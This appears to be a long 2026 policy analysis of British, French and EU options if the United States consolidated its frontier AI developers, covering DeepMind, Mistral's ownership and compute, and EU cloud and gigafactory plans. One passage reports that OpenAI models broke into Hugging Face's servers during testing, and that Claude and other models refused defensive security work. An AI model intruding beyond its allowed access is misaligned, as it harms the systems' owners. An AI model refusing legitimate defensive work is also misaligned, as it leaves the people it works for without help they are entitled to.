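Britain also has its own export controls. They apply mainly to listed military and dual-use goods, software and technology, which probably don't include the weights of a general-purpose model. Ministers could add them through secondary legislation. Google would then need a license to send a copy abroad or to let a London researcher email controlled technology to Mountain View. This could slow the transfer of unfinished work, but it wouldn't affect copies already in the United States. It would also burden every British startup that works with Americans, including those whose growth the government is funding.

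The agreement that ministers signed with Google DeepMind in December 2025 would help even less. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises British scientists priority access to tools such as AlphaGenome, which analyzes DNA, and promises the AI Security Institute priority technical access to Google's frontier models. It runs for 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding under its own terms, and creates no financial commitments. The other party is Google LLC, the American company in Mountain View. Hassabis signed as chief executive, a post that no longer exists.

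Hiring is the one tool that doesn't depend on Google's cooperation. The act cannot stop researchers from moving to California, because it covers only companies and assets. But those who failed to get an American clearance, or didn't want one, would need work. Today a researcher who leaves Google can go to OpenAI or Anthropic, as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper did. A consolidated program would close those alternatives to anyone it refused to clear, which would make a British employer more attractive. Some researchers' contracts might keep them from joining a competitor for several months, though English courts enforce such clauses only as far as they are reasonable.

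| Tool | Shares in the London company | Weights and code already in the United States | London staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act | Could block a sale | Could delay a handover, if Google obeyed | No power over them |
| Export controls | No effect | No effect | Could delay the technology they send abroad |
| December 2025 memorandum | No effect | No effect | No effect |
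| Hiring | No effect | No effect | Could keep people in Britain, without a model |

Blocking a sale would prevent a change of owner, but Alphabet could still deprive the London company of compute, code and work. Parliament could nationalize the company, but Britain would get only the offices, employment contracts and whatever was on local machines. Ministers can offer loans or guarantees to businesses hurt by a final order, and might use that power to keep a research group together for a while, although according to the official guidance such help is expected to be very rare.

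The former DeepMind staff would still be valuable because they know which training methods worked and which failed, which saves a new developer expensive mistakes. British scientists were in a similar position after 1946, but the DeepMind staff would need American chips within months, before their knowledge went out of date.

### The case for going along with Washington

A prime minister would have to weigh DeepMind against everything else Britain gets from the United States. The two countries have shared intercepted communications since the Second World War, in an arrangement that now includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain also relies on American facilities to maintain its Trident missiles. British officials could worry about both arrangements even if Washington never openly threatened them.

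The threat may be weaker than it looks, because the United States also benefits from British intelligence and the nuclear agreement has survived many disputes. But if Britain resisted and misjudged Washington's response, it would lose far more than an AI laboratory. Starmer's polite request in June for an exemption is consistent with caution about that risk.

Accommodation could also protect the AI Security Institute's early access to American models, which depends on the developers' consent. The memorandum with Google covers testing and the exchange of information about signs of accelerating AI progress and new security risks. Without this access and information, the British government would know much less about what was coming. Burnham's warnings in November drew partly on the institute's briefings.

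If the leading developers merged, the institute would depend on one American authority for nearly all of this. It could offer the outside scrutiny that a secret program would lack, from testers whose experience few others can match. That could be the basis of a partnership, with British evaluators working inside the program. But permission to test a model is much narrower than permission to use it, as the June ban showed.

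Britain would have little left to trade once ministers had cleared the transfer and the best people had moved. If it meant to accommodate Washington, it would do better to settle the institute's access and the terms for British users while it could still delay the transfer. The most likely British response to an absorption order is some version of a private protest, a call-in or the threat of one, and then conditional approval.

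### What Britain has spent on developers of its own

Britain's alternative to relying on Google DeepMind is a developer that Washington cannot absorb through a US parent company. In April 2026 the UK government launched the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million fund that invests in British startups and gives them access to state-owned compute. The government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced the fund's first equity investment, in Callosum, which writes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other startups got time on public supercomputers. One of them, Cursive, was founded by former senior DeepMind staff and builds AI agents that keep learning as people use them.

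The whole UK Sovereign AI Fund comes to about $675 million at the exchange rate the Bloomberg column used, less than 1 percent of Chessen and Martell's yearly figure for a modern Manhattan Project. According to the fund's website, *Backing British AI Startups*, a normal investment is £1 million to £10 million. The fund doesn't comment on the size of particular stakes, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. The wider program also includes £282 million for research and development and a £180 million procurement scheme, but the announcements don't make clear how much these totals overlap.

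The compute is just as modest. Each startup can get up to a million hours of time on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that several of them use, has 5,400 of these chips, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. A million hours is therefore about eight days on the full machine. The American developer xAI was already running 100,000 chips at one site in 2024. A British startup could use its allocation to test a new method or train a specialized model, but not to build a competitor to Gemini.

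Ineffable Intelligence comes closest to an allied rival. David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher, founded it in London to pursue superintelligence, and in April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, as Muvija M reported for Reuters. The round was larger than the Sovereign AI fund. The state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, under 2 percent of the total, and the Sovereign AI Unit added an undisclosed sum. The American venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Google and Nvidia joined it.

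Ineffable shows that London can keep some of DeepMind's best people and attract substantial investment to them, but much of that investment is American. A consolidated program might discourage those investors or forbid them to fund a foreign competitor, and the British state would then have to find perhaps fifty times what its bank has paid so far. However, the National Security and Investment Act would protect Ineffable much better than DeepMind, which was sold before the act existed. Because Ineffable has its headquarters in Britain, the US program would need approval to buy control of it, and ministers could refuse.

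Most of the unit's other choices suggest that Britain isn't trying to match American frontier AI. In November it invested in Fractile, which designs AI chips, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The fund states on its website that the UK "does not need to build every model" and can instead define the conditions under which people trust them.

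On December 2 ministers announced the first two contracts from the procurement scheme, worth £5.1 million together, or less than 3 percent of its budget. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), Arondite will receive £3.1 million for a system that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing everything around it. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give the government access to leading open-weight models on British machines.

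Six months after the Claude ban, Britain had begun to pay for a small fallback. The sums spent were tiny, but in the first week of an American cutoff they would do more for Britain than a stake in a young laboratory. If Gemini or Claude disappeared, a ministry with Doubleword's service could move some of its work to an open-weight model, and the armed forces could use Arondite's system to replace a missing model more quickly.

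### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in the summer, has put more effort into international rules than into a national AI developer. In September he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an impartial mediator, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible, had made the subject more urgent.

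The same day, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out what he wants in a "Manchester Compact". The central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Four guardrails follow from it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
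- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A consolidated US program could accept most of this. None of the guardrails limits how large a model anyone may train or how fast, and none rules out a single government-run developer. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which an American president could quote in favor of the program. Independent checks would be harder to accept, because a classified project would have to let outsiders in. If Washington agreed, the AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate to carry out the checks, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Diplomacy through the compact might then secure the access that the memorandum with Google cannot guarantee.

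The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but the Manchester summit is not until November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and disagreements within the British camp. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will therefore ask other countries to accept principles that it hasn't yet written into a dedicated law.

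The role of broker also limits what Burnham can do about DeepMind. He needs American support for the compact, so he will hesitate to call in an American transfer as a threat to national security, or to fund a rival on a scale that Washington would notice. His spending so far suggests the same caution. The latest Budget gave another £500 million, as much as the whole Sovereign AI fund, to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

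Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, which would presumably handle any order to move Gemini. On the Saturday before his November announcement, he called Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to ask what they were seeing in their research. Hassabis is still the natural person for a British prime minister to call, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai now decide what happens to Gemini.

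## France and Mistral

France's position is almost the reverse of Britain's. Its leading AI developer, Mistral, has no American parent that Washington could order to move its work to the United States, but its best model is well behind Gemini, Claude and GPT. A consolidated US program could still try to buy Mistral, hire its researchers, withhold chips from it or undercut its prices. French law offers strong protection against a purchase but weak protection against the other measures.

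### Who owns Mistral

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. In September 2025 the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder, with about 11 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Mistral AI raises €1.7bil as ASML becomes its top shareholder* (2025). ASML also got a seat on Mistral's strategic committee (Invezz, 2025).

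Mistral said at the time that its founders together kept majority control, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. If no shareholder owned more than ASML's 11 percent, the three founders had at most a third of the shares between them, so their control must have come from extra votes or an agreement with other shareholders.

In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The new shares come to about 14 percent of the company. Samsung Electronics led the round with the American firm PSG Equity and an EU-backed fund. Manufacturers led the last two rounds (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists the investors, including Nvidia, BlackRock, Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance, but not the size of their stakes or the founders'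 current share of the votes.

Mensch told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in May that American venture capital firms held less than 30 percent of Mistral (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said he would have preferred European investors, but there weren't any. The September round brought in more American money, and his figure may not have counted Nvidia. American shareholders could press for a sale, but they probably couldn't force one while the founders had most of the votes.

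Mistral's finance chief said in September that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). About 30 percent of its sales are in France and 75 percent in Europe as a whole. Mensch put this year's research and development budget at €1 billion, roughly equal to that revenue, so the company still needs investors to pay for its models. Anthropic's valuation is nearly 40 times Mistral's $24 billion.

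### How far behind the frontier it is

Mistral's best model, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters (weights). Mistral launched a preview on October 6, 2026 and published the weights on October 29. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rates models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports the scores below for Large 4, and *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports those for Fable 5.2. The other scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

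| Model | Country | Score, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

The index doesn't show how many months behind Mistral is. The gap is narrower in coding. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, about the same as the best Chinese open-weight model, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The preview had scored 28 percent three weeks earlier. In *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Downing (2026) describes that preview as the best model from outside the United States and China, though it ranked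 below open-weight models from four Chinese developers.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips that draw about 10 megawatts, which is tiny by American standards. Mensch wants a gigawatt by 2029, a hundred times as much, and thinks even that won't be enough. By his estimate, a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years, more than twice Mistral's valuation. The September funding round, the largest ever for a European technology company, would pay for about 70 megawatts.

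### Buying the company or hiring its staff

France's economy minister can veto an American purchase of Mistral. French law requires a buyer from outside the EU to get approval before it takes control of a French company in a sensitive field, buys one of the company's business lines, or exceeds 25 percent of its voting rights (10 percent if the company is listed). Sensitive fields include defense work and AI research. The minister has 30 working days for a first review and another 45 for a deeper one, and can refuse the purchase or set conditions. A purchase made without approval is void, and the buyer can be fined up to twice the sum invested.

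France has used this power against American buyers. In 2020 it stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, a maker of components for night-vision equipment, and in 2023 it stopped Flowserve from buying Segault, a maker of valves for French nuclear submarines. A bid for Mistral would plainly be an acquisition, unlike an order to Alphabet. Mensch has also turned down would-be buyers and intends to take Mistral public eventually.

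Some governments protect a company with a golden share, a single share that carries special powers such as a veto over a sale. Neither Mistral nor the French government has announced one. French law on golden shares mostly concerns companies the state already partly owned, so ministers would probably have to negotiate one with the founders. It would add little protection against a takeover, which the minister can already block. It could be more useful if it gave the state a say over matters screening may not cover, such as an exclusive license to an unreleased Mistral model.

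The program wouldn't have to buy Mistral to get Large 4, because anyone can download the model. The program would want the company for its researchers or its European data centers, or to remove a competitor. If it wanted only the researchers, it could copy Microsoft, which in 2024 hired most of the startup Inflection's staff and paid to license its models without buying the company. French lawyers could argue that such a deal amounts to the purchase of a business line. But if fifty people resigned and moved to California, the minister could do nothing. French courts enforce a non-compete clause only if the employer pays the employee for it and limits its scope.

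France would lose more researchers to a US partnership that offered the best allied scientists clearances and Californian salaries than to a classified US program that excluded foreigners.

### Chips, Nvidia and Microsoft

Washington could do Mistral more damage by refusing export licenses for Nvidia chips. Mistral's existing chips would keep working, so customers would keep their service, but the company could not build the gigawatt of data center capacity it wants and would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

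France has no substitute to offer. It could lend Mistral time on public supercomputers, which also run on American chips, or ask the Netherlands to bargain with ASML's machines, but the Dutch government would have to take that risk. Mensch told the inquiry that Europe obviously can't compete in AI without foreign suppliers, but he thinks it can sell enough technology abroad to have some leverage over them.

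France's best leverage may be electricity. By Mensch's figure, France has an average surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts, and the American AI industry is running short of power. Ministers could offer a US program sites and electricity in return for chips. But Mensch expects American companies to take up most of the surplus within two years through ordinary contracts, since EU rules require neutral access to the grid. If the French government waits for a US program before bargaining, most of the surplus may already be sold.

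Nvidia and Microsoft give Washington other ways to apply pressure. Nvidia supplies Mistral and owns part of it. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing capacity in Europe. If the US government told Microsoft to withdraw, Mistral might be left with expensive data centers and no customer for much of their capacity. The French state could rent the capacity or guarantee Mistral's loans, though it would need far more money than it has announced.

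### Cheaper American models

Screening laws don't protect Mistral from losing customers. Large 4 costs less than a tenth as much per token (the unit of text that developers pay for) as Fable 5.2, but many customers don't need Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis tested a preview of Large 4 and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It also found that Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open-weight models of similar ability, though Mistral has since cut the model's token use. A US program with government money could still sell models as capable as Mistral's below cost, and France would have to respond with subsidies or public orders.

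Government purchases are not yet large enough to make up for the revenue Mistral would lose in a price war. Mensch estimated that public bodies account for about 20 percent of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones for half of that. The rest comes from private buyers, which the computer maker CII never found on any scale. According to Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for continuity, because they worry that somebody could cut off a closed model. Those customers would be the hardest for an American program to win back, but they might return if it offered long contracts and honored them for several years.

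### What the state has done since June

Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI in mid-June, a few days after the US order. "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," he said, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *France to Invest €655 Mln in AI, Set Up Common Chatbot*. The best-known item is an AI assistant for the civil service, which would serve about a million of the state's 2.6 million employees, according to Maddyness. The rest covers a health chatbot, a platform for public data, compute, research and help for businesses. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* reports that the government gave no breakdown and named no supplier, so it isn't clear that any of the money will go to Mistral.

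There also seems to be no public figure for how much the state has committed since the cutoff. The money comes through France 2030, an investment program that already existed. On June 18 ministers presented 28 winners of a France 2030 competition for AI projects. That competition had opened in September 2025, according to the French government's *France 2030* (2026), so it can't have been a response to the cutoff.

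Earlier spending was slow. France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the state had budgeted €1.1 billion for AI in 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent by the middle of 2025. At that rate, about €230 million of Lecornu's money would be spent by the end of 2028. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, the opposition deputy Valentin complained in July that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant for eight months. He also asked where the government would host the civil-service assistant it had promised for the end of 2026.

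Mistral's public contracts are stronger evidence than the June announcement. Its customers include the state's digital directorate, the national employment agency and the Caisse des Dépôts, a large public financial institution. But Mensch told the inquiry that Luxembourg used Mistral across its central government and that France did nothing on that scale.

The armed forces have gone further. They already work with Mistral, which, unlike Anthropic, doesn't claim a say in how soldiers use its products. On June 19 the defense minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared military AI an essential security interest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). EU treaties let a government set aside normal purchasing rules to protect such interests. The domestic intelligence agency also decided to drop the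 American data company Palantir, as Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* reports.

### The council's proposals

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, responded to the cutoff with a short note that called it a "kill switch" made real. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the council asks for more than Lecornu has funded. It wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers, and it wants France to recruit foreign developers unsettled by American restrictions. It concedes that France is losing the competition for talent, because the country has few frontier jobs outside Mistral and AMI Labs, another Paris developer.

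Their most ambitious proposal is a coordinated effort to build frontier models, beyond what startups and public laboratories do now, with a reserved share of the compute that European taxpayers help fund. They also warn ministers to check who uses the data centers being built in France. If American companies rent most of the capacity, the data centers will do little for French independence. An American service running in France can still be switched off from the United States. Mistral's deal with Microsoft raises the same concern on a smaller scale.

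The council is much less worried about safety. It sees the claim that powerful models are too dangerous to share as a strategy that helps large American companies limit competition. If the French government adopted this view, a French frontier effort would be unlikely to slow down at the US government's request.

### Frontier rival or supplier of hosting

Supporters of Mistral as a frontier rival can point out that it trained Large 4 on a small fraction of the compute its American competitors use. The jump in the model's Terminal-Bench score after three more weeks of training suggests that more compute would bring further gains. A company that trains its own large models also keeps together people who know how to do it, something CII, with its American license, never fully achieved. Mensch wants Europe to invest hundreds of billions before American companies take the surplus electricity.

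The funding gap suggests otherwise. Mistral's research budget is just over 1 percent of Chessen and Martell's yearly figure for a modern Manhattan Project. Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that the company has turned its relative weakness into a selling point by concentrating on integration, local installation and control over data. In its own September announcement, Mistral played down the contest to build the most powerful model and emphasized customers' control over their AI. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) is more hopeful and describes Mistral as combining models, compute and applications into a position it can defend.

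Mensch puts the gross margin on hosting at around 50 percent, and that profit helps pay for training. But chips that serve Microsoft's customers can't train Mistral's next model at the same time, and a hosting company doesn't need the best model. On present evidence, Mistral is becoming a European supplier of hosting and customized models that also trains good models itself. To make it a frontier rival, France and its partners would have to spend many times what they have promised.

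The more modest version could still be useful in an emergency. In July, during testing, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to respond, but Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to a Chinese open-weight model. Large 4 could offer a European alternative. It scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they declined the task.

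An American program with a model at 65 on the index would be unlikely to rush its safety tests because a French company had reached 26. Chinese developers are closer. But Mistral would still complicate consolidation because it publishes its weights, and Maier notes that anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards with further training. A US program could restrict access to its own models while open-weight models like Mistral's kept improving, somewhat behind the American ones.

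### The 2027 presidential election

Mistral has been closely linked to Macron, who can't run again in 2027. But his successor is unlikely to abandon the idea of French AI, since Philippe, Attal and Bardella all took up the cause of sovereignty after the June order. The idea also fits a French habit of self-reliance that goes back to de Gaulle's nuclear force. In *Accès à Fable 5*, Midy, a deputy from Macron's camp, asked Parliament how voters would feel if the deterrent, or the takeoff of a French fighter jet, depended on Trump.

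The candidates could still disagree about what counts as French. Valentin, who belongs to a right-wing party allied with Bardella's, objected that Mistral's main investors were from outside Europe. That was exaggerated in July, when the Dutch company ASML was the main shareholder, but Samsung has since invested. A nationalist president might demand a golden share or refuse foreign money, and Mistral would then need French capital that Mensch says he couldn't find. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a left-wing deputy, questioned Mensch about a planned data center campus near Paris in which Mistral has a small stake. He asked about farmland, electricity and an Abu Dhabi fund's role in the project. A president who shared those concerns might delay the compute that a frontier effort needs.

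The new president will also appoint the government, including the economy minister, who decides on foreign takeovers. If the US government consolidated its AI developers during the French election campaign, the outgoing French government could block a bid for Mistral within weeks, but it would have little authority to promise the years of spending that a French rival to the US program would need.

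## The European Union's common spending and procurement plans

A French president who wanted a rival to the US frontier program would probably turn to the European Union for money and customers. The EU can pass one law that binds public buyers in all 27 member states, and can combine many governments' orders into one. It also runs the bloc's trade policy, so it could answer an American cutoff by restricting American services across a market of 450 million people, which France couldn't do alone. But the EU budget is only about 1 percent of its members' income, and each government still decides whether to block a foreign takeover on security grounds.

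Most of the Union's plans cover chips, data centers and cloud services, all of which a frontier developer would need. An allied rival to the US program would also need a developer to train the models and enough customers to fund the next one.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its Technological Sovereignty Package on June 3, 2026, nine days before the US order on Claude. The package contains two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0, as well as a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy system. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology that keeps hospitals running (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

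The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and hasn't recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent. One danger the Commission lists is that a unilateral decision abroad could interrupt service.

The act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. The requirements below follow Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), and the shares come from Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

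| Level | Main requirement | Who could supply it | Estimated share of public uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays on infrastructure in the EU | The big American providers, with services they already sell | 70% |
| 2 | Independence from foreign countries and a transparent software supply chain | Some foreign firms, if they can prove there is no foreign interference | 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | European firms, and firms from countries the Commission recognizes | 9% |
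| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain | European firms only | 1% |

The Commission's estimates of these shares are rough because it based them on discussions with just three public authorities. By its estimates, foreign providers would lose between 1 and 10 percent of government cloud contracts (Centre for European Reform, 2026). If the Commission recognized the United States as a trusted country, American firms could compete for level 3 contracts, and so for everything except the top 1 percent.

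The text of the draft makes it hard to believe that the United States would be on the list of trusted countries. To qualify, a country must have no measures that compel a cloud provider to disrupt its service or that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June looks like such a measure. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, still thought in July that the United States would probably be on the list.

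The act has a larger gap for frontier AI. Its definition of a cloud service includes the delivery of an AI system over the internet but excludes the system itself and its underlying model. A European-owned cloud could therefore apparently qualify for the upper levels while offering an American model. If the act had been in force on June 12, a ministry that used Claude through such a cloud could have complied with the rules and still lost access that evening.

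Public buyers would also have to give bidders some credit for contributing to a European cloud and AI industry, and this rule does cover AI systems. But the draft requires the credit to be "ancillary and not decisive". According to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious but spare the US*, only 15 of 120 points would purely favor European bidders, so an American bidder that led by 16 points on performance and price would still win.

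Governments would also aim to make a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small and medium-sized firms. That could help startups, but Mistral's revenue is too high for it to qualify as a small or medium-sized firm.

### Critics on both sides

In November, Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written with a legal scholar from the University of Amsterdam, judged the act more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. One of its objections is that the stricter levels apply only to activities that help preserve "public order", which leaves out most of what public bodies do. In *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), CISPE, a trade body for European cloud providers, welcomed the definitions at levels 3 and 4 but warned that foreign subcontractors could get around them.

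The Commission's own forecasts support the critics. The Commission wants European providers to hold 30 percent of the market by 2035, but they reach only 17 percent in its most optimistic scenario.

Large American technology companies have the opposite complaint. On the day the act came out, their trade association called it discriminatory and predicted it would fragment the market (Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*).

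Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replies that the upper levels are strict. Only European companies can reach level 4, and American ones would find level 3 very difficult to reach because a US law, the Cloud Act, can force them to hand over data they store abroad. The draft adds that most public services don't need the highest levels.

It also gives a legal reason for the narrow scope, and this reason seems more convincing. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has to open many public contracts to American bidders. The agreement has an exception for measures that protect public order, and the Commission built the act around that exception. An act that reserved all public contracts for Europeans would probably break the agreement.

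The share could rise above 10 percent, however. Each government would assess which level each of its activities needs, taking into account the harm a disruption would do, and the Commission could overrule an assessment it found too lax. After another American cutoff, governments could move hospitals or tax offices up a level without a new law. But buyers could still ignore the levels if no adequate service existed or if compliance cost too much, and both could easily be true of frontier AI.

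### Where the two laws stand

The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, must both approve the act. In November, members of the Parliament were pressing for the act to give Europe more control over essential technology, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Jones Day expects the text to remain largely unchanged, with final adoption targeted for late 2027. Governments would then have a year to assess their activities and up to another year to move to a new provider, so some ministries might not switch until around 2030.

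Chips Act 2.0 is also still a proposal that needs both institutions' approval. It would speed up permits for chip projects, expand cooperation with partner countries and introduce a "quality label" for chip-making regions, according to w.media's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package to boost chips, AI, cloud* (2026). The package's figures include €120 billion more for semiconductors and €200 billion for data centers by 2036, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that these are mostly targets for investment the Commission hopes others will make. No European company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training a frontier model, and a company that started now would need years to design one. Chips Act 2.0 would therefore do little before about 2030 for an ally that Washington excluded.

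### The gigafactory money

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI. Investors had already pledged €150 billion of it. The plan included a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where European companies and scientists could train very large models.

The tender for these sites opened almost 18 months later, on July 30, 2026. It now covers up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips and three with at least 100,000. The headline total is €30 billion, but Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) found that the only firm EU commitment was about €1 billion. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts the EU's planned contribution at €5 billion, which would leave national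 governments to provide another €5 billion.

| Source | Headline amount | What stood behind it in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | About €5 billion | About €1 billion firm, with the rest dependent on the next long-term budget |
| National governments | About €5 billion | An expectation that they match the EU's €1 billion; France planned €100 million |
| Private investors | About €20 billion | Whatever the winning consortia can raise |

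The public money would buy computing time on the chips. EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and national governments, would sign contracts with the winning consortia together with the participating governments. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this as guaranteed demand for projects that private industry would mostly own and run. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so France's €100 million would cover about 2 percent of one.

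Seven sites of the minimum size would hold 600,000 chips, far more than the 3,800 that Mistral used to train its best model. But public users would get only the computing time that public money bought. If the EU and national governments paid €2 billion toward a €30 billion project and received a proportional share, they would have the equivalent of about 40,000 chips, spread over several sites. Those chips could train many models of Mistral's size, but xAI had more than twice as many at a single site in 2024. Startups, universities and public authorities would also have to share them. If the full €10 billion arrived, the public share would be about 200,000 chips.

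The opening dates are slipping. The tender was due to close on November 12, with awards in early 2027 (european.cloud, 2026). A week before the deadline, EuroHPC extended it for one part of the tender so that governments could finish their budget procedures. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives deadlines of December 3, 2026, and February 4, 2027. Since the winners still have to raise money and build, the first new sites are unlikely to open before 2028.

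*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, but these can't oblige the US government to grant export licenses. Until the chips arrive, the gigafactories are as exposed to a US refusal as Mistral's planned expansion.

### Who would train the model

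The Union already pays for model training on a small scale. Its largest such project at the start of 2025 was OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 universities, companies and computing centers are building open models for European languages. The project's budget of roughly €37 million is far too little for a frontier developer.

The Cloud and AI Development Act would go further by creating "frontier AI priority projects". At least three member states would have to take part and pool computing time. The EU would at least match their contribution if it had enough free capacity in its own share of EuroHPC's machines. The draft defines frontier AI as general models that "approach, reach or exceed" the state of the art, so a project could qualify without catching up with US developers.

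This is the closest thing in the package to an allied rival to the US program. France, Germany and the Netherlands, for example, could back one developer without any other member state having to join. But the act offers only computing time and has no dedicated budget for salaries or data, though existing EU research programs may contribute. A developer would still need private investors or national treasuries to cover most of its costs. The matching rule also wouldn't apply until the act itself applied.

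Some researchers want a single public laboratory instead, which they call a "CERN for AI" after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have jointly funded since 1954. In a 2025 blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated that the laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is about as much as the whole gigafactory program, but it would fund one institution with its own staff and a mission to train advanced models.

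The Commission compared the gigafactories to a CERN for AI when it announced them, but they will rent out computing and won't employ a central research team. In November 2025 it also started RAISE, a "virtual institute" that gives scientists money and computing for AI research and has €107 million for its pilot phase.

CERN has a director, a permanent staff and annual contributions that members must pay, all of which would suit a frontier AI laboratory. But CERN can take a decade to build a machine, while an AI laboratory would have to buy new chips every year or two. CERN's physicists also publish their results, whereas members of an AI laboratory that wanted commercial or military advantages might disagree about whether to release its models' weights.

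### Budgets, sites and American suppliers

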